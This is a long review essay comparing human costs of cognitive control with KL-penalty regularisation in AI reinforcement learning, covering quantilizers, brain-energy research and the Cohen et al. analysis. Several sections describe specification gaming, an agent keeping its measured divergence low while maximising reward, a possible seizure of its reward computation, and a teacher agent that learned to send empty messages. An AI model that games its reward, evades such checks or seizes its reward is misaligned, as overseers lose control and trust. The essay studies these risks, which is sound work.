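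Mental control presents a similar problem. In the Stroop task, people can attend more to the ink colour, suppress the word, or wait for more evidence before they answer. In one of the group's experiments, people worked through Stroop trials at their own pace while the experimenters varied the gain for a correct answer and the loss for an error. Larger gains led people to take in the relevant evidence faster and require less of it before responding, while larger losses led them to require more. People therefore adjust several settings at once, and different combinations can earn the same reward.

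Suppose, for example, that good performance needs a total of 10 units from attending to the colour (t) and suppressing the word (d). Both t = 5, d = 5 and t = 9, d = 1 meet that requirement. If the cost is proportional to t² + d², the even split is best. If the cost instead depends on the squared distance from a default of t = 4, d = 0, the best combination is t = 7, d = 3, which keeps some of the person's usual emphasis on the colour.

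Regularisation also keeps small errors from changing a plan much. Suppose the task sets two nearly identical targets, t + d = 10 and t + 1.01d = 10.05. The only exact solution is t = 5 and d = 5. If the person misjudges the second target as 10.10, an error of half a percent, the exact solution jumps to t = 0 and d = 10. If the person instead minimises the squared misses on the two targets plus 0.01 × (t² + d²), the same misjudgment changes t and d by less than 0.03 each.

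Ritz and colleagues conclude that control costs may come from the mind's flexibility and need not reflect limited capacity. They draw support from physical effort, where the cost that explains people's movements grows roughly with the square of muscular force, although the energy used should grow only in proportion to force. Several studies of working memory have found a similar square law for mental effort, though others have not. The square law does not match the KL formula exactly, but the two are close for small changes in probabilities, where KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of the change.

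The theory predicts that if the penalty applies to any departure from the default, people who are used to exerting a lot of control should find it hard to stop. An experiment by Bustamante and colleagues (2021), which Ritz and colleagues describe, fits this prediction. People could choose to name the ink colour or read the word, and learned that some colours and words made the harder option pay better. When the experimenters later combined these features so that the harder option was a poor choice, people had trouble giving it up. Ritz and colleagues caution that the participants may simply have kept trying hard, without any change in what came easily to them.

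Applied to machines, this theory implies that developers need a penalty more for larger networks, contrary to the usual expectation about hardware. A larger network has more ways to earn the same reward, and the penalty selects among them. The theory does not require a large penalty, though, because a very small one is enough to break a tie. In Dymetman's calculation, an ideal policy keeps the default's proportions among correct answers even as β approaches zero. Guarding against errors takes a larger penalty, and its size depends on the size of the errors. A developer could also break ties without reference to human habits, for example by favouring the shortest answer. This would stabilise training without holding the agent to any familiar standard of conduct.

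These explanations can all be true at once. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy use, opportunity costs and limits on processing, and adds that the brain's control circuits gradually weaken with use. If several of these explanations are true, an AI agent could share some of the reasons for human control costs and lack others.

### Does breaking a habit take effort?

Holton and Holton reject the idea that the feeling of effort signals cost. They object that its defenders need two incompatible notions of cost. Suppose someone reads a hard book, worth 10 units, instead of watching television, worth 5. The reading feels effortful. Once the book becomes absorbing and its value rises to 15, the feeling disappears, although the television is worth as much as before. Here effort seems to depend on how the current activity compares with the alternative. But someone cycling up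 a steep hill to a party still feels the strain even when the news that Beyoncé has turned up raises the party's value to 1,000 units. In this case effort seems to depend on the absolute cost.

Their other objection is that people ignore many costs without feeling any effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a telling-off from the teacher, but watching television is not hard. Holton and Holton propose that people feel effort when they resist a signal, such as hunger, pain, fatigue, anxiety or frustration, that pushes them toward some behaviour.

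One of their examples bears directly on the KL formula. A man on his way to a bar with a colleague turns left out of habit, toward home. The colleague points out the mistake, and he turns right without any struggle. They argue that lighting a cigarette is hard to resist because of the craving, not the habit. If they are right, acting out of character need not feel hard merely because it is unusual.

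Piray and Daw's model can survive this objection because it describes what people choose and how often they make mistakes, without claiming that people feel every penalty. The man did turn left first, as one would expect from a learned default. The objection does more to weaken the hope that a KL penalty could reproduce human restraint. On Holton and Holton's account, someone tempted to falsify a record might struggle because they are anxious about being caught, but would feel nothing comparable when honestly filling in an unfamiliar form. The KL penalty would be the same for both acts if they were equally rare under the default. An AI agent could therefore have the same β as a person and still lack the signals that make wrongdoing hard for people.

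### A setting that nobody can reach

Even if the brain computes β and adjusts it to circumstances, the person may not be able to change it at will. The brain also adjusts the pupils to the light, yet people cannot widen them just by deciding to.

In *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026) tested what people change when they try harder. Twenty volunteers did the Stroop task, alternating between runs "with maximum exertion" and runs "as relaxed as possible". When they had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour, exertion raised their accuracy from 94.0% to 95.7% and cut their average response time from 859 to 717 milliseconds. The researchers then fitted a model with one parameter for the motivation to answer correctly and another for the strength of the habit of reading the word.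 Motivation was clearly higher in the maximum-exertion runs. They found no clear change in habit strength, although the version of the model in which both parameters changed was the most probable, at 65%, against 35% for the version in which only motivation changed.

People told to try as hard as they could did not clearly weaken the habit itself. One suggested explanation is that people may lack direct access to the mechanisms that set a habit's strength, and another is that changing it may take longer than an experiment. The evidence is modest. It comes from one task and a small group, it does not rule out that some individuals weakened the habit, and the study included no runs at a natural level of effort. It also does not show that β is fixed, because greater motivation and a smaller β have the same effect on choices in the KL formula. People can evidently reduce a habit's influence for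 a while by caring more about the result.

Other people have even less access to a person's β. An employer who wants staff to act against their habits can pay them more, give them practice or hire someone else, and a rival company has the same options. Neither can directly set a lower β in a human brain. Even if drugs could change it, no company could apply a new value to its whole workforce overnight. If the brain sets β from experience, β can change only as each person gains experience.

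An AI developer can do the equivalent by lowering β for every copy of an agent, and a competitor can follow without anyone's consent. This difference would remain even if people and AI agents had the same reasons for a control cost and started with the same β. A law or an industry agreement could set a minimum β, but inspectors would then have to find out what value each company had used.

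## The case that the default matters more than the price

If every company obeyed a law that fixed β, their agents could still behave very differently, because the KL penalty only measures distance from each agent's default. Suppose falsifying a record earns 5β more reward than keeping it honest. The best policy under the penalty falsifies about 0.015% of records if the default probability of falsifying one is one in a million, and about 60% if it is one in a hundred.

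Raising β would not fix the worse default. As β grows, the agent's behaviour approaches the default, so an agent that falsifies one record in a hundred by default will still falsify at least that many as long as false records earn more reward. If honest records earn more, a strong penalty holds the agent closer to its bad default. If an honest record earned 5β more than a false one, the rate of falsification would fall to 0.007%, but doubling β with the same rewards would raise it to 0.08%.

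Work on training for accuracy also suggests that the default matters. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that a KL penalty helps a model generalise when the base model is already capable. When the base model is weak, the penalty can hold back learning, because valid steps that are unlikely under the base model stay unlikely. However, the formula does not always make the default more important than β. If β is small enough, the reward can outweigh any default that gives the rewarded act some probability. The case for the default rests on the limit to what a high β can achieve and on doubts about the defaults that developers use.

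### Two bounds on harm

The quantilizer, a proposed design for safer agents, relies on the default without using a KL penalty. Jessica Taylor named it while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top tenth of its default distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

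Picking from the top tenth makes each action in it ten times as likely as it was under the default and rules out every lower-ranked action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the general rule that a q-quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as its default does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the default's, however wrong its ranking is.

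The KL penalty has a corresponding bound. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives the exponential solution in general form, and the bound follows in two lines. The best policy multiplies the default probability of action a by exp(r(a)/β)/Z. Since Z is the default's average of exp(r/β), it cannot be smaller than that expression at the lowest reward. The multiplier is therefore at most

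exp( (highest reward − lowest reward) / β )

Applied to a harmful act with a default probability of one in a million, the two bounds give these limits.

| Rule | Setting | Largest multiplier | Limit on the act's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL penalty | reward range 2β | 7.4 | 1 in 135,000 |
| KL penalty | reward range 5β | 148 | 1 in 6,700 |
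| KL penalty | reward range 10β | 22,000 | 1 in 45 |
| KL penalty | reward range 14β | 1.2 million | none |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves its behaviour unchanged. Under the KL penalty, the same change widens a reward range of 2β to 20β and removes the limit. In the summarisation task for which Ziergler and colleagues set β to 0.1, two summaries need to differ by only 1.4 standard deviations of reward to reach the table's last row. Other penalties loosen more slowly as rewards rise. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a term based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, and proves that the multiplier then cannot exceed 1 + (maximum reward)/β. At a maximum reward of 14β, the multiplier is at most 15, so the probability of the million-to-one act stays below 1 in 66,000.

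If an act has a default probability of 1%, a 0.1-quantilizer may perform it up to 10% of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer may perform it every time. Neither rule distinguishes a harmful act from a useful one that people perform equally often.

Both bounds apply to a single decision, and small multipliers compound over many decisions. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a simple example in which an agent chooses repeatedly between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with a default probability of one half for each. At β = 1, the agent chooses the rewarded action 73% of the time, less than one and a half times its default rate. But 37 such choices in a row are more than a million times as likely as under the default. A quantilizer that picks from the better half of its options at every step can make a sequence a million times as likely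 in 20 steps. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps keeps the factor at 1/q, but the agent must then compare the plans in advance.

The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the kind of mistake the designers made. Carey divides the designers' true goal into an explicit reward that the agent sees and an implicit part that it doesn't. If the implicit part can only subtract from performance, and lowers the human demonstrators' performance by an average of 1 unit, it lowers a 0.1-quantilizer's by at most 10 units. If the implicit part can add or subtract without limit, only pure imitation of the demonstrators has a guarantee.

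Carey then tried quantilizers on three simple tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. A car stuck between two hills earned reward for moving right instead of for reaching the finish, a simulated hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the reward exploited the fault in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than they did by the true measure. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better at hopping than plain imitation of the human players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, and copying the humans would have been safer there.

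### A predictor instead of a person

A guarantee relative to human behaviour is useful only if the default is human behaviour. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that the default is usually a model trained to predict people, and argue that this difference can make the KL penalty unreliable for a capable agent.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training a predictor on human data makes KL(human ‖ predictor) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ predictor) small. But KL(agent ‖ human) can still be infinite, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to a third.

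Suppose careful people never delete an audit log, but a predictor gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. That error adds only 0.001 nats to KL(human ‖ predictor), because the divergence is averaged over what people do, and they never delete the log. An agent that deletes it 10% of the time has an infinite divergence from the people but a divergence of only 0.37 nats from the predictor.

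More data would reduce the predictor's error in familiar situations. But in new ones, a careful predictor has no evidence to rule an act out, so it must leave the act some probability, which a reward-seeking agent can then amplify. Cohen and colleagues prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then shifts weight toward programs whose predictions come true.

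For any program p that predicts human behaviour well, there is another program, p′, that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs, and then predicts that people will act to maximise a given reward. To do this, p′ needs extra code to recognise E, compute the reward and search for a good plan. It also needs a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. If all this takes Δ bits, p′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of p.

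Until E happens, p and p′ predict equally well, so no amount of data about people changes the ratio of their weights. When E first occurs, the predictor therefore still places at least 2^−Δ of its weight on programs that predict reward maximisation. It gives every course of action in the reward-maximising plan at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the plan does, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof calls for multiplying, so its bound in nats is looser than necessary but still true.

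According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event there is a policy with nearly the highest possible reward whose total divergence from the predictor is no more than the length of the extra code. This bound holds however long the agent goes on acting and however safe the people in the training data were. Suppose the code takes 200 bits. Spread over 100,000 tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, so someone monitoring the average divergence would see almost nothing. The default could give the agent's plan a probability as low as 6 in 10⁶¹, too low for it ever to turn up by sampling, yet the KL penalty would be only about 139β. If the plan earned an extra 0.01 of reward per token, or 1,000 in all, the extra reward would exceed the penalty at any β below about 7.

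Cohen and colleagues note that a policy can also keep its total divergence low by imitating the default until something unprecedented happens and changing its behaviour then. An unprecedented event can be simple to describe, such as the arrival of the trillionth time step. Extra training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving car development, where developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

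The degree of danger depends on assumptions outside the proof. Cohen and colleagues take near-maximal reward to be a bad sign in itself, since a very capable agent might only be able to get it by seizing control of whatever computes its reward. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists within the KL limit, but not that training would find it. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a real network might rule out strange acts either more or less firmly than this ideal reasoner does. The length of the extra code is also hard to estimate for any real system.

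Changing the measure of distance does not obviously help. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions to gain probability are those that are best for the faulty reward, even when the default is a perfect copy of the trusted human. A limit of 0.05 would let an agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to about 5%. KL divergence at least keeps an act at zero probability if the default gives it zero probability, so they still use it and look for a better default.

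### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a real network by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's default. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

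They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it stopped it from learning at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a set total divergence per conversation, and ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

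The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty teacher message tended to get an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model predicted more of them from the pattern in the transcript, so the agent could continue while using almost no more of its budget. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent.

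A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always behave in a way that the default would only about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing in reply to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the people behind the training data than from the model that predicts them. They did not count real conversations, so their estimate is a guess, though a reasonable one.

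GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The longer conversations halved the divergence per token but brought the behaviour no closer to normal. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence.

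This is a small result from 2024, and both the model tested and the model used as judge are old. The behaviour it found, a teacher saying nothing, is unhelpful but hardly dangerous. The experiment also leaves out part of the theory, since silence was a simple behaviour for the base model to continue, but not because maximising reward is simple. Later experiments bear on the theorem only indirectly. *ARMOR* (2026), for example, found that KL penalties delayed instability in training a mathematics model without preventing it, and that anchoring to the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly. Those failures concern accuracy and may not have the cause that Cohen and colleagues describe.

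In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader suggested measuring the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of a conversation would have to look normal as well as each token. A summary such as "the teacher never replied" might reveal odd behaviour that token-by-token measurements miss. The reader added that someone would have to test whether odd behaviour produces improbable summaries.

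### What people fall back on

These works study machines, so the comparison with people is an inference. In Piray and Daw's model, a person's default comes from their own past actions, whereas a base model's default is an estimate of what other people would write. So a person acting on habit has no direct counterpart to the gap between a predictor and the people it predicts. For example, someone who has closed the accounts honestly every month for ten years acquired that default by doing it, not by inference from a sample.

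People's habits also give them less guidance in new situations. If someone with no relevant experience faces ten possible actions, and their default gives each the same probability, a harmful action starts at 10%. Taking it with certainty then has a control cost of only 2.3β, compared with 13.8β for an action that starts at one in a million. Habits learned elsewhere don't always help either. When Piray and Daw moved the goal to a different room, their trained model tended to enter the old room first. On the KL account alone, people have little more protection in new situations than machines do.

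Whatever extra caution people show there must come from something else. It may come from anxiety, which Holton and Holton list among the signals people find hard to resist, or from the presence of other people. A new clerk who is unsure whether a payment needs a second signature can ask a colleague, copy what the others do or leave the payment until tomorrow. If the clerk gets it wrong, someone may object, and the clerk will act differently next time. A base model learned from records of people asking and objecting, so it can produce similar text, but a high probability of writing "let me check" does not make a reward-seeking agent stop and wait for the answer.

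Correction by others works best on visible mistakes that everyone survives, and it can also teach bad habits in an office where falsifying records is normal. A person's default also drifts toward whatever the person keeps doing, as in the earlier example of the habitual falsifier. A frozen reference policy stays the same unless developers replace it during training, as some do, so a machine's default can be steadier than a person's.

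Human defaults can also be harmful in themselves. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, about 5% of the people who reported their own die rolls did so dishonestly. If that 5% were the default, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked reports by payment could be dishonest in up to half of them, and a 0.05-quantilizer in all of them. People had money at stake, so the 5% is not a pure measure of habit, and small dice games do not show how often people would do something catastrophic.

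Cohen and colleagues assume only that their demonstrators avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear, not that they are good in every way. People who sometimes pad an expense claim could still provide an excellent default for an agent that must never disable a power grid. But a base model learns to predict everyone who wrote its training text. If one in a thousand of those writers would describe sabotage approvingly, and nothing in the text shows who is writing, an accurate predictor has to assign some probability to an approving description.

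### A default that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor as a remedy. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages the probabilities given by all its hypotheses about human behaviour. The pessimistic one keeps only the more plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

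Suppose that under one plausible hypothesis, a bookkeeper enters a difficult item honestly 95% of the time, delays it 5% of the time and never falsifies it. Under another, the figures are 90%, 8% and 2%. The predictor takes the lower figure for each action, which gives 90%, 5% and 0%, and asks for help in the remaining 5% of cases. Since it gives falsification zero probability, no agent with a finite KL budget can choose it. In an unfamiliar situation the hypotheses disagree more, so the predictor asks for help more often.

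Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle behind the pessimistic predictor as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the hypotheses kept include the true description of the human, the predictor gives every action a probability no higher than the human does. A policy's divergence from the predictor is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so any upper limit on the first also holds for the second. This provides the guarantee that was missing because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

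A plausibility cut-off that is too strict may exclude the truth, but if it is too loose, some far-fetched hypothesis will assign zero probability to each action and the agent will do nothing but ask. An earlier proof by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda offers some reassurance. It shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of asking can be at least 10% only a finite number of times. In the meantime, a human has to be available, and the agent has to be allowed to do nothing.

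Nobody can yet build this predictor. Like Solomonoff induction, it requires weighing every possible program, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same thing. They also accept that an agent kept this close to human behaviour may never reach the highest levels of performance. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a comment in a newsletter by the research group Forethought.

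Developers can already train models to abstain when unsure, although current methods do so through the reward rather than the default. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explains that ordinary training on verifiable rewards discourages abstaining, because a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so a guess can only help. Models trained this way were worse at abstaining than their own base models, even when they expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning. Leading models of the time rarely abstained on school mathematics problems even when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 100. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, guessing at that penalty is worthwhile only for a model that is more than 99% sure.

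*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports better results from a training method that gives the model the fallback of abstaining. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a four-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from about 79% to about 9%, while its success rate fell by about 3 percentage points. A smaller model with the same kind of fallback, trained with a more standard method, ended up abstaining on every training problem. When trained with the new method, it solved 21% of the problems and declined 58%.

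## Whether the human cost is fixed, and what it consists of

The argument that humans have a natural protection depends on the cost of acting against habit being fixed. "Fixed" could mean that the cost never changes, that it changes but not at will, or that it can fall but never reach zero. A resting heart rate, for example, is fixed in the second and third senses but not the first. Training lowers it over months, but nobody can choose a new rate on the spot, and it stays above zero while the person is alive.

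People who think biology fixes the cost of control usually point to energy. Philipp Haueis of Bielefeld University, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Thinking Takes Energy*, argues that the energy required for thinking helps explain why human attention is limited and why machine learning, "unconstrained by biology", develops differently. But energy can explain why people stick to their habits only if control uses noticeably more energy than habit does and people avoid control for that reason.

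### The energy bill for hard thinking

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review, reports that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's glucose use by only about 5%, a figure from earlier work by the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle. The whole brain runs on about 17 watts, so a 5% rise is a little under one watt. On these figures, eight hours of hard thinking would use about 6 kilocalories more than eight hours of rest, roughly the energy in 1.5 grams of sugar.

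Individual studies disagree about how much the brain's energy use rises during a task. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, 2025) found only a few studies that measured the whole brain, and their results ranged from an increase of about 10% to no significant change. The regions that a task depends on may use up to 50% more energy, but other regions often use less at the same time. In whole-body measurements, professional chess players tested in a laboratory did not use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting and resting.

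*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) estimates that about 20% of the brain's energy goes on operating costs that vary with mental demand. The 5% figure is smaller because it measures only how much the brain's total energy use rises when a task begins. A resting brain also sends signals, remembers and daydreams, so it is already using much of that 20%.

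Jamadar and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study by Hahn and colleagues (2020) that is evidence against the idea that people avoid hard tasks because of the energy they use. The relationship between glucose use and the coordination of brain networks changed most when participants went from rest to the easiest level of a task, and harder levels added little. People who are already working will still give up money to avoid a harder level. If energy were the reason, one would expect the brain's use of energy to change most as tasks got harder.

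The closest evidence for a penalty on unusual actions, whether easy or hard, concerns novelty. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite one study in which parts of the brain used about 10% more oxygen in response to unpredictable images than to predictable ones. They also report that energy use tends to be highest while people learn a completely new skill and can return to its starting level after training. Unfamiliar behaviour may therefore use extra energy at first, but practice can remove at least some of the difference.

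Even if the brain's total energy use rises only slightly, energy could still run short locally. *On the coupling and decoupling of mind wandering and perception* argues that mental activities compete for a limited supply of energy in the brain, so a demanding visual task leaves less for daydreaming. Goldfarb and Henik (2014), in *Is the brain a resource-cheapskate?*, suggest that the brain is economical with each task but spends what it saves on other processes, even useless or unpleasant ones. For example, an idle mind soon begins to wander, whereas resting the legs does not make a person start moving their arms.

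If they are right, the brain's total energy use stays nearly constant because it is always close to its limit, and control takes energy away from other activity. The cost of control would then depend on the value of that activity, as in opportunity-cost theories, so it would vary even though its cause is metabolic.

### The glucose dispute

The best-known energy theory of self-control holds that each act of control uses up blood glucose and leaves less for the next. In 2007 Gailliot and colleagues reported that people who had just completed a demanding self-control task did worse on a second, and that a glucose drink removed the difference. Psychologists call this decline ego depletion.

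The theory has not held up well. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, point out that blood sugar falls far less during such tasks than it must to impair thinking. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that later researchers failed to reproduce the benefit of the glucose drink, and that others doubt whether ego depletion occurs at all. The theory also does not easily explain why seeing, which uses a lot of energy, does not tire people in the same way.

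*Mental Work Requires Physical Energy*, a defence of the glucose theory, replies that intense visual stimulation does lower glucose in the visual part of the brain, whether or not seeing feels like work. It adds that if glucose and thinking weren't linked, it would be hard to explain why people with very low blood sugar think poorly. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal studies in which mental tasks reduced glucose in particular brain regions, even when blood glucose stayed the same.

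These findings show that the brain needs glucose and can run short of it locally, but not that ordinary self-control uses enough to change what people do. If looking at a bright pattern drains local glucose without making people avoid looking at it, a local drop in glucose cannot fully explain the cost of control.

Even some defenders of the idea that willpower is limited no longer describe it as a fuel. The psychologist Roy Baumeister compared self-control to a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with training. In *Training Willpower*, Audiffren, André and Baumeister (2022) attribute this fatigue to a build-up of adenosine, a chemical that weakens the brain's control signal. They acknowledge the dispute over ego depletion but argue that there is separate evidence for fatigue after long periods of concentration, including two reviews in which demanding mental work reduced athletes'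 endurance.

### Saving energy for later

Christie and Schrater look for the limited supply inside the brain. Astrocytes, cells that support neurons, store a small reserve of glucose as glycogen. In experiments on mice, this reserve kept the optic nerve responding for up to 20 minutes after researchers removed all glucose from its surroundings. The nerve kept responding longer when it had more glycogen. In rats with extremely low blood sugar, brain glycogen supported activity for about two hours.

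Their model treats the energy in astrocytes and neurons as fluid in two connected buckets, with blood refilling both. The brain can recruit more neurons to do a task better, but this drains the buckets faster. A controller adjusts effort from moment to moment to earn the most reward over minutes or hours. It may limit effort early to save energy for the end.

In this model, the cost of control is the reward from the tasks it displaces, so the brain does not need to dislike effort for its own sake. Suppose a person has enough reserve for ten hard tasks before the next rest. If they expect only eight, one extra task costs nothing. If they expect twelve, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 units of reward, they should skip the two least valuable. An extra task would then displace the one worth 3, so its cost is 3. The control cost therefore depends on what the person expects to do before resting,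 even when the reserve is the same.

The evidence for this theory is indirect. Glycogen accounts for only an estimated 1% to 6% of the brain's energy use in normal conditions, and experiments on a mouse's optic nerve do not test self-control. Christie and Schrater offer the model as a simplified account of one brain region. Even so, it shows that a cost with a physical cause can vary.

### A day of difficult work

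Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) made the most direct attempt to connect a rising control cost with brain chemistry, in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*. They had 40 people do computer tasks for six and a quarter hours, with a new letter appearing every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the letter's colour determined whether people judged its case or decided if it was a vowel. The required judgement switched 12 times in every 24 letters for the 24 people in the hard group, and once for the 16 in the easy group. In the other task, the hard group compared each letter with the one three places earlier, and the easy group with the one immediately before.

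After each block, participants chose between a small reward with little or no drawback and 50 euros with a larger one, which might be a wait, half an hour of mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike or a chance of getting nothing. The researchers had adjusted the small rewards so that everyone began the day choosing the small reward about half the time.

As the day went on, the hard group increasingly chose the low-cost options, but the easy group did not (p = 0.02 for the difference between the groups' trends in the fitted model). The shift appeared when the cost was waiting, mental effort or physical effort, but not when it was risk. The hard group's pupils also widened less during the choices, which Wiehler and colleagues interpret as a sign that the group put less effort into deciding.

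Participants did not seem to recognize this change, although it showed clearly in their choices. Both groups said they felt more tired as the day passed, with no significant difference between them. Both also stayed more than 80% accurate, and the hard group's accuracy fell no faster than the easy group's, so neither reported fatigue nor accuracy would have revealed the change.

In the KL formula, a larger β would have made people respond less to differences in value between the options. The analysis found no significant change in this response, although 40 people are too few to rule one out. It did find a change in a constant preference for the low-cost option. If someone goes from choosing that option half the time to 60% of the time, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5. With β unchanged, the formula produces the same effect if the default favours the low-cost option by 1.5 to 1, or if every high-cost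 option loses 0.4β in value. This comparison with the formula is an inference, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the choices alone.

Wiehler and colleagues also measured glutamate, the chemical that most neurons use to excite one another. By the end of the day, the hard group had more of it than the easy group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in control, but not in the part of the brain that handles vision. They propose that during long periods of control, glutamate builds up between cells, where it can be toxic, and that to prevent harm the brain raises the cost of further control.

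Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, calculates that the extra glutamate cannot have built up in the space between cells, as proposed. Glutamate levels differed between the groups by 10% to 11%, or about 1 millimole per litre of brain tissue. The space between cells is a fifth of that volume, so if all the extra glutamate were there, it would reach about 5 millimoles per litre. That is more than a thousand times the normal level and about a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes. If every synapse released its stored glutamate at once, the scanner's signal would rise by only about 0.15%.

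The experiment also had no scan before work began, and the gap between the groups came from a decline in the easy group, not a rise in the hard one. Möller suggests that the easy task may have become automatic and needed less energy. An increase in glutamate is also not unusual in itself. *Working Memory Modulates Glutamate Levels in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Woodcock, Anand and colleagues, 2018) cites rises of 2% to 4% during simple visual and movement tasks.

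Möller's criticism is about the chemistry and doesn't cast doubt on the shift in choices. Wiehler's group had found the same shift toward immediate rewards in an earlier day-long experiment, along with reduced activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, and had seen similar signs in overtrained endurance athletes. These findings give some support to the idea that the cost of control grows with use, though they all come from related studies by the same group. Möller accepts that control may exhaust some other resource in the brain.

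### What people charge for mental work

Fatigue raises the cost of mental effort over a day, but payment can persuade people to make the effort anyway. Otto and colleagues review many experiments in which larger rewards made people concentrate harder or choose more demanding work. These results don't necessarily mean that the cost fell, since a larger reward can outweigh an unchanged cost. Some people have accepted physical pain to avoid the hardest levels of a letter-matching task like the one in Wiehler's experiment.

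An auction comes closer to measuring the cost itself. In *Wagers for work*, Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024) asked 100 people online to name a fair wage, from 1 to 5 points, before each of 32 short rounds of attention and memory tasks. A computer then made a random offer. If the offer was higher than the wage, the person did the task and received the offer. If it was lower, they did an easy task for less. People do best under these rules by naming the wage they actually think is fair, because asking for more could lose them a round they would have been glad to do, and asking for less could leave them doing the task for too little.

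People asked for an average of 2.8 points to match letters two places back, 2.4 to match the previous letter, and 2.4 to spot any letter that appeared three times in a row. The last task requires keeping two letters in mind, just as the two-back task does. Master and colleagues fitted models to separate the costs and concluded that taking in new information and resisting interference were more costly than holding more items. Errors had little influence. The cost of mental work therefore has several components, whereas the KL formula has a single coefficient, β.

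These costs did not rise or fall over the session. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the day-long experiment, because 32 short rounds may be too few to cause much fatigue. The auction could not identify tasks that someone would do for nothing or pay to do, because the lowest wage anyone could name was 1 point.

The wages also varied with how much people said they enjoyed thinking. Those who reported strong enjoyment asked for less than those who reported moderate enjoyment, but those who reported little did not differ significantly from either group. Master and colleagues found clearer links between the tendency to avoid thinking and the costs their models estimated.

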